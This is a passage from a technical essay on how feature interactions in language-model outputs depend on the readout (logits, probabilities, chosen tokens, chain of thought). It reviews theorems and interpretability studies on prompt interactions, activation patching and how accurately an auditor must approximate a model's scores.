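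3. That average can't be large unless pₘ is tiny. The sum of n features exceeds t on at most a fraction e^(−t²/2n) of inputs, and as a result its average over any share p of the inputs is at most √(2n ln(1/p)).
4. Adding up the increases gives at most 2 Σ pₘ √(2n ln(1/pₘ)). With many rivals, this is largest when each takes an equal share 1/k of the inputs, which gives 2√(2n ln k).

Kane states the theorem without a constant, but these steps give one. For 99,999 rivals, √(ln k) is about 3.4, and the bound for a million features is about 9,600. This is 12 times majority's value, but less than 1% of the maximum. Kane also shows that the bound is tight up to a constant factor. If the rivals' halfspaces face in random directions and each takes a share of about 1/k, they overlap little and their influences nearly add up.

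With 17 features, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is enough for parity, which has the highest possible total influence. If there are a million features instead, the choice of any one token from the same vocabulary has a total influence far below the maximum for that many features.

Peres's argument with random blocks turns this into a bound on noise sensitivity. Each rival's lead stays additive when the features in a block flip together, so the set of inputs where A wins is still an intersection of k halfspaces in the block variables. The probability that noise at rate δ changes whether A wins is then at most 2√(2δ ln k), apart from rounding 1/δ to a whole number. For 99,999 rivals this is 9.6√δ, compared with 0.8√δ for a single additive score. To be sure of capturing 90% of the decision's Fourier weight, an auditor would need interactions up to order 46,000, compared with about 320 for a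 single additive score.

The additivity of the logits matters for this step. Kane's bound on total influence holds for any monotone comparisons, but the bound on noise sensitivity doesn't. Kane's counterexample is the tribes function, an OR of ANDs on separate groups of features. Noise at a rate of only 1/log n changes its output with a probability that doesn't shrink as n grows.

Everything above concerns whether one particular token wins, and the answer can be very different for a whole class of tokens. For example, the logits 2cS − c² can be used with a million features and one token for each of the 100,000 middle values of S. These values run from about −100,000 to 100,000, and the standard deviation of S is 1,000, so practically every random input falls within this range. If the tokens alternate between German and English words as c increases, the language of the reply matches the parity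 of the million features on practically every input, and its total influence is practically a million. Kane's theorem still limits the influence on each word separately.

### Feeding the chosen token back

A language model chooses a token, adds it to its input, and then chooses the next one. Each chosen token is a discrete outcome that the next logits can use as a feature. Repeating the XOR example in this way produces parity with only three tokens.

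In the first step, the logits of tokens A, B and C are 1, x₁ + x₂ and −(x₁ + x₂). Let z be +1 if A wins and −1 otherwise, so z = −x₁x₂. In the second step, the logits are 1, z + x₃ and −(z + x₃). A wins if z and x₃ differ, so the new value of z is x₁x₂x₃. After n − 1 steps, z is the product of all n features, apart from a sign that depends only on n. Each logit is a sum of at most two variables.

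*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves a general version for a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1. The choice between them at each step is a linear threshold function of the features and the tokens so far. A threshold circuit is a network of gates that each compute such a function. Malach's model outputs the value of one gate at each step, so it can reproduce any threshold circuit with T gates in T tokens. A circuit of polynomial size can do any computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, finishes in polynomial time. A model with additive logits can therefore do the same if it writes enough tokens before its answer.

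XOR takes two steps in this setting. First the model outputs whether both features are present (AND), which we encode as z = +1 if they are and z = −1 if not. The second step uses the score x₁ + x₂ − 2z − 1, which is +1 when exactly one feature is present and −1 otherwise.

A model can extend this to parity by counting in binary. For seven features, the first token records whether at least four are present. If so, the next score subtracts four from the count, and the second token records whether at least two remain. The third token likewise records whether one is left. If five features are present, the model writes 1, 0, 1, and the last digit shows that the number is odd. Every score is additive in the features and the earlier digits. Counting up to a million takes 20 binary digits, so the model can find the parity of a million features in 20 tokens, whereas a single score would need an interaction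 among all one million features.

Malach uses the term "length complexity" for the number of tokens required. For a given class of next-token predictors and a given class of target functions, it is the smallest T such that, for every target function, some predictor in the class always produces the right answer as its T-th token. Additive logits can compute the parity of any subset of n features with a length complexity of order log n. Malach also considers a model in which each step can only take the parity of at most k earlier values. Its length complexity is proportional to n/k, because it must combine the features in a tree. A million features would take about a million steps in pairs, or about a thousand in groups of 1,000. Larger groups require fewer tokens but are harder to learn. For a broad family of methods that includes variants of gradient descent, the time to learn the parity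 of k unknown features grows roughly as (n/k)^k.

Malach also trained a model with about 162 million parameters on short children's stories. It predicts each token from the previous 64 and is linear up to its softmax. GPT-4 graded the grammar of its stories at 6.3 and their plots at 5.2, compared with 6.9 and 5.6 for a transformer with a million parameters. The stories are often grammatical but sometimes make little sense. They show that additive logits and repeated choices can produce recognisable prose, but not that the model carried out long computations like the binary count.

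### Reusing the same weights at every step

In Malach's construction, every step can have its own weights, while a real language model uses the same weights for each token it generates. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) use a single linear threshold function to produce every token. They show that it can still reproduce any threshold circuit, but the number of steps in their construction grows exponentially with the number of layers. A circuit with n inputs and s gates in L layers can take up to (s + 2)^L · (n + 1) steps. In the binary count for a million features, each of the 20 gates depends on all the earlier ones, so there are 20 layers and the upper bound is about 7 × 10³² steps.

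*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) reduces the number of steps to order s² for a circuit of s gates, regardless of the number of layers. The neuron multiplies the most recent token by one weight, the token before it by another, and so on. If it outputs one gate's value at step 2 and uses that value at step 5, the connection between those gates must use the weight for tokens three places back. Another pair of connected gates three steps apart would have to share this weight, even if the circuit requires a different one.

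Magen and colleagues avoid such collisions by choosing the steps from a Sidon set, a set of numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference. The numbers 1, 2, 5 and 7 form one, with differences of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The neuron outputs gate values at the chosen steps and zeros at all others. The largest number in the set determines the number of steps, and a construction by Erdős and Turán gives Sidon sets of s numbers whose largest member is of order s². The features also need a special arrangement at the start of the text. This arrangement depends on n and s but not on the circuit. Any method that outputs each gate's value once and uses it directly, with its original weight, needs on the order of s² steps for some circuits.

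Seeing the intermediate tokens makes such a neuron much easier to learn. Each token is then a labelled example of one linear threshold function, and linear programming can find weights that fit all of them. Magen and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these neurons in general from inputs and final answers alone, provided that one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them.

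*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) finds a similar contrast for a one-layer transformer that learns the parity of k features. Training on the final answer alone takes a great many gradient steps. One gradient step is enough if training also rewards correct intermediate parities and the model sees the correct earlier values when it computes each one.

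### Thresholds inside the network

A network can use the result of a threshold without writing a token, because a unit in one layer can output a thresholded value that the next layer adds to others. Joshi and colleagues point out that an intersection of halfspaces is a threshold circuit with two layers. The first layer compares A with each rival, and the second checks that A has won every comparison. So applying argmax to additive logits is like adding two layers of threshold units to the network.

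The two-step calculation of XOR also works inside a network. Let a hidden unit z compute AND, and let the logit be x₁ + x₂ − 2z − 1. This logit is additive in x₁, x₂ and z. Now replace z with its Fourier expansion, −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂:

x₁ + x₂ − 2z − 1 = −x₁x₂

The single-feature terms and the constant cancel, leaving only an interaction. The logit has degree 1 in the last layer's features and degree 2 in the first layer's features.

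With more units, the difference can be as large as the number of features. For an even number n, let hidden unit hⱼ be +1 when at least j of the features are present and −1 otherwise. Each unit is a linear threshold function. The logit h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − … − hₙ − 1 is +1 when an odd number of features is present and −1 otherwise. With a million features, this logit is a sum of a million hidden units with weights of ±1, plus a constant, but written in the original features it is a single product of all one million, apart from its sign.

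Networks usually have smoother units than these, such as ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Magen and colleagues' theorem also holds for ReLU networks, with real numbers in place of tokens. In an experiment, they recorded the unit activations of a small image classifier on 4,000 images and trained one ReLU neuron to reproduce them in sequence. The neuron agreed with the classifier on 99.5% of test images. A sequence of simple steps could thus replace the classifier's layers with almost no change in its decisions, although the neuron had many weights and needed the classifier's intermediate values for training.

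An auditor who wants to list the terms of a logit therefore has to choose a layer, and the list may be short for one layer and enormous for another. This fits what Ma and colleagues measured. They found that logits were usually further from being additive in the features of earlier layers.

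## What changes between logits, probabilities and chosen tokens

The interactions found in a model depend on which layer the features come from and which output researchers expand. Researchers have expanded logits, log-odds, log-probabilities and accuracies. A model's log-odds can have no interactions even when an interaction has a quarter of the weight in the expansion of its choices, so a measured order of interaction applies only to the output that was expanded.

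### One additive model and its outputs

Suppose three features affect the choice between two tokens equally, so that the log-odds of the first token are β(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), where β is the strength of each feature. Each term in this sum involves only one feature, so none of the log-odds' weight is on interactions.

If L is the log-odds of the first token, its probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)). A single sampled token is random, so we expand its average. If the first token counts as +1 and the second as −1, this average is 2p − 1 = tanh(L/2) = tanh(β(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2).

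The sum of the three features is ±1 or ±3, so the expected outcome is ±t₁ or ±t₃, where t₁ = tanh(β/2) and t₃ = tanh(3β/2). As with majority, symmetry rules out a constant and pairs. The three features also play identical roles, so the expansion must have the form

a(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + b·x₁x₂x₃

With all three features present, 3a + b = t₃. With two present, a − b = t₁. Solving these equations gives

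a = (t₁ + t₃)/4 and b = (t₃ − 3t₁)/4

and the third-order share of the weight is b²/(3a² + b²). At β = 1, a is 0.342 and b is −0.120, for a share of 4%. At β = 2, they are 0.439 and −0.322, and the share is 15%. As β grows, t₁ and t₃ both approach 1, and the expansion approaches that of majority, with coefficients of ½ and −½ and a share of 25%.

At β = 1, switching on the third feature always adds 2 to the log-odds. When the other two features disagree, this raises the probability from 27% to 73%, a gain of 46 percentage points. When they agree, the gain is only 22 points. If the model always outputs the more likely token, the third feature changes the output only when the other two disagree.

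A user can move between these cases by setting the temperature T, a positive number that divides every logit before the softmax and so replaces β with β/T. Halving T takes this model from β = 1 to β = 2 and raises the third-order share from 4% to 15%, although the network computes the same logits. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches argmax. At high temperatures the share is about (β/T)⁴/12, which soon becomes negligible as T rises.

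Many studies use the logarithm of the probability instead, and this creates a different interaction:

log p = L/2 − log(2 cosh(L/2))

The first part is additive. The second part stays the same when L changes sign, so it can contain only a constant and pairwise interactions. The table gives the share of the non-constant weight that is on interactions.

| Strength β | Log-odds | Log-probability (pairs) | Expected outcome (triple) | Likelier token (triple) |
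|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5% | 0.4% | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 12% | 4% | 25% |
| 2 | 0 | 18% | 15% | 25% |
| 4 | 0 | 20% | 24% | 25% |

### Log-odds against the whole vocabulary

With more than two tokens, researchers often use the log-odds of one token against all the others combined. These log-odds equal the token's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other logits. That logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, and it creates interactions in the same way.

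In the earlier example with three tokens, "Ja" has a logit of 1, "Yes" has x₁ + x₂ and "Sure" has −(x₁ + x₂). The log-odds of "Ja" against the other two are 0.31 when x₁ and x₂ differ and −1.02 when they are equal, so their expansion is

−0.36 − 0.66x₁x₂

These log-odds have no single-feature terms, even though each logit is additive and so is the difference between any two logits. An interaction in this kind of log-odds therefore doesn't prove that the logits have interactions.

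### Interactions that a change of scale removes

An interaction is removable if some increasing function of the outcome is a sum of separate feature effects. In the example with three features, the interaction in the probability is removable because converting probabilities to log-odds eliminates it.

Loftus pointed out the problem for memory experiments in *On Interpretation of Interactions* (1978). Suppose a treatment raises the probability of recall more in one group than in another. The treatment may still have strengthened memory equally in both groups, because the probability of recall increases with memory strength but not necessarily linearly. Wagenmakers and colleagues surveyed psychologists, textbooks and journal articles for *On the Interpretation of Removable Interactions* (2012), and found that the problem was still largely unknown in the field.

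No rescaling can remove a crossover, where a feature raises the outcome in one context and lowers it in another. Suppose x₁ raises the outcome when x₂ is present and lowers it when x₂ is absent. Write f(+,−) for the outcome when only the first feature is present, and so on. Then f(+,+) is greater than f(−,+), and f(−,−) is greater than f(+,−). Every increasing function preserves both inequalities, and adding them gives

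f(+,+) + f(−,−) > f(−,+) + f(+,−)

In a plain sum, changing one input has the same effect whatever the other input is, but in a crossover the effect reverses when the other input changes. XOR is a crossover, and so is a double negative. The word "never" makes a review more positive before "fails" but more negative before "impresses".

If two features each push the outcome in one direction only, rescaling the outcome can remove their interaction. One input has the highest outcome, its opposite has the lowest, and the other two fall in between. Stretching the top or bottom of the scale can make the sum of the highest and lowest outcomes equal the sum of the middle two, which leaves no interaction.

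With four features, an additive score can fail to reproduce a rule even when each feature always pushes the decision in the same direction. An example is the rule "refuse if the request concerns a poison and names a person, or if it concerns a weapon and a school", where each feature can only make a refusal more likely. The model refuses a request with poison and person and one with weapon and school, but answers one with poison and weapon and one with person and school. Each pair contains every feature exactly once, so an additive score has the same total over both pairs. To reproduce the rule, that total would have to be positive for the refused pair and negative for the answered pair, which is impossible.

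Rescaling also can't remove interactions from a hard decision, even one made by thresholding a plain sum. A decision has only two values, and changing them multiplies every interaction by the same factor. The decision doesn't preserve the score's distance from the threshold, so we can only ask whether some additive score has the right sign on every input, which the threshold degree determines.

### Interactions between the words of a prompt

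Two lines of research measure interactions between parts of a prompt. They replace some words or sentences with a placeholder, run the model on many such masked prompts and expand the output as a function of which parts remain. The first line uses the Fourier expansion, and its main papers are by Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, and by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*. The second line uses sums of AND and OR terms. Its recent papers are by Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, by Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, and by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on example responses.)

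| Study | Models and inputs | Output expanded |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | DistilBERT, 160 film reviews | Logit of "positive" |
| | Llama-3.2-3B, 200 reading questions | Log-perplexity of the original answer |
| | GPT-4o mini, one puzzle | Log-probability of "True" minus that of "False" |
| Butler and colleagues | DistilBERT, 20 film reviews | Logit of "positive" |
| | Llama 3 models, 100 reading questions | Log-perplexity of the original answer |
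| Lou and colleagues | 16 open models, 40 prompts | Log-odds of one next token against all others |
| Qin and colleagues | 50 open models, multiple-choice exams | Log-odds of the correct answer against all other tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 open models, before and during fine-tuning | Log-odds of the first response token against all others |

Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over the tokens of an answer. Half of the reading questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the other half require counting, adding or sorting facts from a paragraph.

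A hundred words have about 79 million subsets of up to five words, too many to test individually. Kang and colleagues instead find the large interactions by masking words in patterns that make many Fourier coefficients add up to a single number. When one large coefficient dominates the sum, shifting the pattern either reverses the sum's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words belong to the interaction. Each shift gives a noisy clue about those words, and an error-correcting code combines the clues to identify them. For a hundred words, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model.

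Most of the large interactions they found involve fewer than five words. This is partly because the code they chose identifies interactions of up to about five words and becomes unreliable beyond that. They checked the expansions on 10,000 random masks for each input. On long inputs, the fit was up to 20% better than that of methods that give each word a separate effect. They measured fit by R², the share of the variation that the expansion explains, so any strong higher-order interactions would lower R².

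The output for the film reviews is a logit, so the readout could not have produced the interactions there. The same is true of the puzzle, because a difference of two log-probabilities equals a difference of two logits. The puzzle was a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini had to judge whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, and it wrongly answered "False" 92.1% of the time. The expansion contained a fourth-order interaction between "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley" that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This is a single prompt, but it shows that a difference of logits can depend on four words together.

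The results for the reading questions are less clear because their output contains log-probabilities, which can have pair interactions even when the logits have none. Kang and colleagues compared the interactions with sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. However, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human annotations are a flat list, which doesn't show how the sentences combine. The annotations can confirm that the method found the relevant sentences, but not that the model combines them as the interaction describes.

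### Large interactions tend to contain smaller ones

Butler and colleagues reduce the number of model runs about tenfold by fitting decision trees to the outputs for masked prompts. The trees' Fourier expansions are easy to compute. At each split, the coefficient for a set without the split feature is the average of the two branches' coefficients, and the coefficient for the same set with that feature added is half their difference. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep the quality of the fit, both for film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for a model that matches images with captions.

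The method works because removing one member from a set with a large interaction usually leaves a set that also has a large interaction. Butler and colleagues tested this by dropping one member at a time from each of the largest interactions. On average, more than 80% of the resulting sets were also among the largest, in both the review and the caption tasks. In simulations without this nested structure, the trees fitted much worse.

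A majority decision has none of this structure. Dropping one feature from a triple leaves a pair, and all pair terms are zero for majority. Dropping the feature from a single-feature term leaves the constant term, which is also zero. The rate for majority is therefore 0%, even when the score behind it is a plain sum. A search method that works well on a model's logits may thus fail on its chosen tokens.

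### Sums of AND and OR terms

An AND term adds a fixed amount to the score when all of its words are present. If v(S) is the output with only the words in S left unmasked, the effect of a pair is

v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither)

For larger sets, the formula becomes an alternating sum over all subsets. An OR term adds its amount when at least one of its words is present. OR terms can make the list much shorter, since replacing a single OR of ten words would take 1,023 AND terms.

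The order of a term doesn't mean quite the same as in the Fourier expansion. Let yᵢ be 1 when word i is present and 0 when it is masked. The rule "at least two of three words are present" then becomes

y₁y₂ + y₁y₃ + y₂y₃ − 2y₁y₂y₃

This expression has no single-word terms, although three quarters of the rule's Fourier weight is on single features. Plain sums look the same in both notations, and the highest order is the same, but the distribution over orders can be very different.

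AND terms alone can match the output for all 2ⁿ masked prompts exactly, whatever the model computes, because there are as many terms as prompts. The empirical finding is that few terms are large. Lou and colleagues masked only combinations of ten chosen words in each prompt, which gives 1,024 masked prompts and about twice as many possible AND and OR terms. Their paper and one by Zhang and colleagues report that typically only 50 to 150 terms have a noticeable effect. Qin and colleagues found that the largest 3% or 5% of terms closely reproduce the scores on all masked versions of a question.

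Lou and colleagues also compared the terms that two models use for the same prompt and next token. They counted a term as shared if it was large in both models and had the same sign. On average, models shared 2 to 22 terms, while 58 to 78 were specific to one model. The shared terms generally involved fewer words and had larger effects. Between the more advanced models, they accounted for 61% to 77% of the score, measured by the net totals of the shared and model-specific terms.

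Zhang and colleagues tracked the terms during fine-tuning. Within roughly the first 1,000 training steps, the models lost many high-order terms whose positive and negative effects nearly cancelled. Most of the surviving terms were low-order. The researchers added up only the surviving terms, converted the total to a probability and compared it with the correct token. The surviving terms predicted the test data better than the removed terms did. The researchers regard the removed terms as noise, but they measured the cancellation on the complete prompt. If some words are missing, some of the terms switch off and the rest may no longer cancel.

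The test adds up the terms and then converts the sum to a probability, so the list of terms only has to describe the score. A list that described the probability directly would need extra terms for the interactions that the conversion creates.

### The same answer from different scores

A readout can also hide differences between scores. Qin and colleagues gave the models each multiple-choice question in five formats, which differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. They called a term stable if it kept its sign and its size stayed between half and double the original. Even when the model chose the same answer in two formats, 60% to 80% of the large terms were unstable. When the answer changed, about half of the terms reversed their sign and at most 7% were stable.

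The instability was greatest for terms that involve more than two thirds of the words. Larger models, fine-tuned models and models given worked examples were more stable overall, but most of the improvement was in low-order terms.

Part of the instability may come from the arithmetic. An AND term of ten words is an alternating sum of 1,024 outputs. If each output has an independent error, the error of the sum is typically 32 times that of a single output, compared with 1.4 times for a one-word term. A Fourier coefficient averages the outputs instead of adding them, so for ten words its error is typically 1/32 that of a single output. Kang and colleagues prefer the Fourier expansion for this reason. Lou and colleagues' fit can adjust each output by up to 1% of the difference between the scores of the complete and the fully masked prompt. Without such a correction, independent errors of 1%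 could grow to 32% in a ten-word term.

Because the terms can change between formats, an auditor who lists them for one format can't assume that the list applies to another, even if the answers are identical. Such a change doesn't prove that the model reasons differently in each format.

### Interactions between parts of the network

Butler and colleagues also expanded an accuracy, using attention heads as the features. Attention heads move information between token positions in a language model. For each group of three neighbouring layers they tested in Llama-3.1-8B, they switched off 5,000 random subsets of the 96 heads and recorded the share of 120 multiple-choice history questions that the model still answered correctly. Interactions had a markedly larger share of the weight in late layers than in early ones, mainly because of interactions between heads in the same layer.

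Ma and colleagues found the opposite trend, possibly because they measured logits rather than accuracy. Accuracy is an average of hard decisions, so the readout can create interactions even if the heads' effects on the logits add up. Heads in the same layer don't receive each other's outputs, so any interaction between them must arise afterwards.

Another possible cause is that when Butler and colleagues switched off some heads in a layer, they scaled up the output of the others to compensate. With half the heads switched off, each remaining head counted twice as much. The experiment therefore introduced an interaction, because the effect of one head depended on how many others in its layer were active. Expanding the logits from the same runs would show how much of the effect comes from the readout.

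*PolySAE* measures the error in reconstructing a network's activations. In four language models with up to about two billion parameters, adding products of two and three features to a plain sum left this error about the same. The products still seem to make the features more useful, because properties of the text were easier to read from them, with F1 scores improving by about 8% on average. Neither result measures how the features combine in a logit or a choice.

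### Evidence that scores have a simple form

Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied changing a model's behaviour without retraining it, either by putting examples in the prompt or by adding a steering direction to the activations. They treated both methods as changing the model's belief in a concept, and found that the two effects add up in the logarithm of that belief. This additive model predicted behaviour well in tasks with many examples.

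A sum of this kind can produce sudden changes in behaviour. Suppose steering adds 4 to the log-odds. If the examples have brought the log-odds to −8, steering raises the probability from 0.03% to 1.8%, which few users would notice. If more examples have brought them to −3, the same steering raises it from 5% to 73%. The two methods therefore interact strongly when measured in probabilities, but the interaction is removable because their effects simply add in log-odds.

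The result concerns the total effects of the examples and of steering. It doesn't imply that the effects of individual words within an example add up, or that the effects of many steering directions do. When Ma and colleagues combined 16 directions, the directions' effects on accuracy did not add up.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found another kind of simplicity in a model's logits. They arranged the logits in a table, with a row for each prompt and columns for possible responses. The table has a low approximate rank, which means that weighted sums of a few rows come close to reproducing all the others. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's logits for unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

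A low-rank table can describe many responses compactly, but low rank doesn't limit how many features interact. For example, if every entry is the parity of a million features of the prompt, multiplied by a number that depends only on the response, the table has rank 1, but its entries contain an interaction of order one million.

Rank also depends on the readout. Taking the exponential of each entry, as the softmax does before normalising, can turn a table of rank 1 into one with the highest rank its size allows. This happens, for example, when the logits are aᵢbⱼ, every prompt has a different aᵢ, and every response has a different bⱼ.

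### Which output to measure in activation patching

Activation patching is a standard way to find which parts of a network matter for a behaviour. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measure how much the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the choice of measure can change which components appear important, and they generally recommended the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers.

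Probabilities can hide the effect of components that lower the right answer's probability. Suppose that restoring such a component lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 2. A probability of 50% would fall to 12%, but a probability of 1% would fall to 0.14%, so the component would seem to have almost no effect. The logit difference would fall by 2 in both cases.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) gave similar advice in *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching*, and also warned against relying on all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy. If three components must act together to change the answer, patching any one of them may leave accuracy unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda recommended using more than one measure, because a logit difference doesn't show whether a component supports the right answer or suppresses the wrong one, and it ignores every other token. In the three-token example,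 comparing "Ja" only with "Yes" would miss the inputs on which "Sure" scores highest.

### Abilities that appear abruptly

A similar dispute concerns abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing metrics. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. When p rises steadily from 0.8 to 0.95, the share of perfect answers jumps from 11% to 60%. Metrics that give partial credit made several reported jumps look gradual. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) replies that on some tasks, even under continuous metrics, performance stays at chance until the model's training loss falls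 below a certain level. The choice of metric therefore explains some of the jumps but not all. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) examines a related difficulty in predicting scores on multiple-choice tests. Accuracy on these tests depends on the probabilities of the few listed wrong options as well as the right one, so a smooth forecast for the right answer alone can't predict the score.

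## How accurately a score must be known, and whether behaviour reveals it

An auditor usually has only an approximation of a model's score, such as the additive models with 17 coefficients that Ma and colleagues fitted to logits. If an approximation is never off by more than η, it can give the wrong decision only where the margin, the score's distance from the threshold, is at most η. The "Sorry" score x₁ + x₂ − 1 is always at least 1 away from zero, so any approximation that stays within 0.9 of it reproduces every decision. A score with many features usually has no such gap around the threshold, and the number of wrong decisions then depends on how many inputs lie near it.

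### Explained variance and wrong decisions

Researchers usually report the average error of an approximation instead of the maximum, as the share of the score's variance that the approximation explains. Suppose the score and the approximation are both roughly normal, as sums of many small contributions tend to be, and the threshold is at the mean. The two decisions then differ on a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of inputs, where ρ is the correlation between the score and the approximation. *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions* (2026) uses the geometric form of this rule, in which two halfspaces disagree in proportion to the angle between them. The noise sensitivity of majority follows the same formula, with flipped features in place of approximation error.

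For a least-squares fit, ρ² is the share of variance explained. At 99%, ρ is 0.995 and arccos(ρ)/π is 0.100/π, so the decision is wrong on 3.2% of inputs. A rough calculation agrees. Measured in standard deviations of the score, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 0.1 and an average size of 0.08. A normal score has a density of 0.40 per standard deviation near its mean, and 0.40 × 0.08 is 3.2%.

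Now suppose the threshold is 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the decision fires on only one input in a million. The last column below gives the share of these inputs that the approximation misses when its own threshold is set so that it fires equally often.

| Variance explained | Wrong decisions, threshold at the mean | Firings missed, one-in-a-million decision |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 58% |
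| 99% | 3.2% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 6% |
| 99.99% | 0.3% | 2% |

To cut wrong decisions to a third, the unexplained variance must fall to about a tenth. Ma and colleagues found medians of 1.5% to 8.2% unexplained variance for late layers. If the logits were normal and the threshold were at the mean, these would correspond to wrong decisions on about 4% to 9% of inputs.

Rare decisions are harder to reproduce because the inputs that trigger them exceed the threshold only slightly. When the threshold is 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, the scores that cross it exceed it by an average of only 0.2 standard deviations. An approximation that explains 99% of the score's variance has a typical error of half that. A least-squares fit also varies slightly less than the score, so it misses about a quarter of the firings instead of a fifth unless the auditor lowers the fit's threshold to compensate.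 These misses barely affect overall accuracy, because the approximation is wrong on less than one input in a million either way.

An auditor who can check alarms by hand can easily reduce the misses to 1% by lowering the approximation's threshold from 4.75 to 4.57 standard deviations. The approximation then fires 2.4 times per million inputs, and about three in five of these alarms are false.

This remedy relies on the normal distribution. Suppose instead that one feature is present in one input in a million and adds ten standard deviations to the score, and that the threshold is six standard deviations. The feature contributes only 0.01% of the variance, so an approximation that omits it explains 99.99% of the variance but misses almost every firing. No reasonable change of threshold would fix this.

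### Scores of higher degree

A score with interactions can be close to zero much more often than a normal variable is. Carbery and Wright proved a limit on this for normally distributed features. If a score of degree d has a root-mean-square size of 1, then

Pr[|score| ≤ η] ≤ C · d · η^(1/d)

where C is a constant that depends on neither d nor the number of features. The exponent 1/d can't be improved, as the powers of a single normal variable g show.

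| Score | Inputs where the score is within 1% of its root-mean-square size from zero |
|---|---|
| g | 0.8% |
| g² | 10% |
| g³ | 26% |
| g⁴ | 43% |

The score g² is never negative, but an approximation that is too low by 1% of the root-mean-square size is negative on 10% of inputs. Ignoring constants, to keep wrong decisions to 1% in the worst case, the error must be at most 1% for degree 1, 0.01% for degree 2 and 0.0001% for degree 3. For many scores, much larger errors would still keep wrong decisions to 1%. For example, a sum of products of many separate pairs, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + …, is roughly normal, so the arccosine formula applies.

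On/off features can violate the bound even at degree 1. In the score x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, the first two terms cancel when x₁ and x₂ differ, which happens on half of all inputs, and x₃ alone then determines the sign. Dropping x₃ leaves an approximation that explains 99.99995% of the variance but is zero on those inputs. Whichever way it breaks the tie, it is wrong on a quarter of all inputs. The invariance principle, which O'Donnell covers in the book's last chapter, rules out such cases when no single feature has much influence on the score.

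### A guaranteed margin

If a score of degree d is scaled to lie between −1 and 1 and always stays at least γ away from a threshold of 0, then some polynomial of degree about (d/γ) · log(1/ε) is within ε of the decision on every input. This polynomial comes from substituting the score into a one-variable polynomial of degree about (1/γ) · log(1/ε) that is within ε of −1 from −1 to −γ and within ε of +1 from γ to 1.

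Opinion polls work on the same principle. Suppose the score is the average of a million features, at least 55% of which always agree, so γ is 0.1. If we draw 601 features at random, allowing repeats, and the score is s, each draw is +1 with probability (1 + s)/2. The probability that the sample's majority is +1 is therefore a polynomial of degree 601 in s. With a 55–45 split, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time, so interactions up to order 601 are enough to come within 0.014 of the decision. Polling needs a degree of order 1/γ², but the best polynomials need only order 1/γ, which is a few dozen here if constants are ignored.

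Without the 55% condition, the closest vote among an odd number of features near a million is 500,001 to 500,000. The margin is then about one millionth, and a reliable poll would have to include nearly every feature. The formula gives a degree above n, so it is no help here. This is consistent with majority's high approximate degree.

A stronger result holds for additive scores. If the score is at least γ away from zero on every combination of features, the decision depends on at most 1/γ features. Flipping a feature changes the score by twice the size of its weight. A flip that changes the decision must move the score by at least 2γ, since the score is never between −γ and γ, so that feature's weight must be at least γ in size. The sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, because the score stays between −1 and 1, so at most 1/γ features can have weights that large.

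An additive score whose decision depends on a million features therefore can't have a guaranteed margin above one millionth. A larger margin is possible only if the guarantee is limited to a restricted set of inputs, such as those that occur in practice. The polynomial is still accurate on that set, but the argument about flips fails because flipping a feature may produce an input outside the set.

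### Compact proofs of accuracy

Bounding the gaps between a model's logits is enough to prove that it makes the right choice. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 small transformers that each read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The output is correct when the true maximum has the highest logit. They wrote programs that compute a lower limit on accuracy from a model's weights, and proved that the programs give a valid limit for any weights of the same shape.

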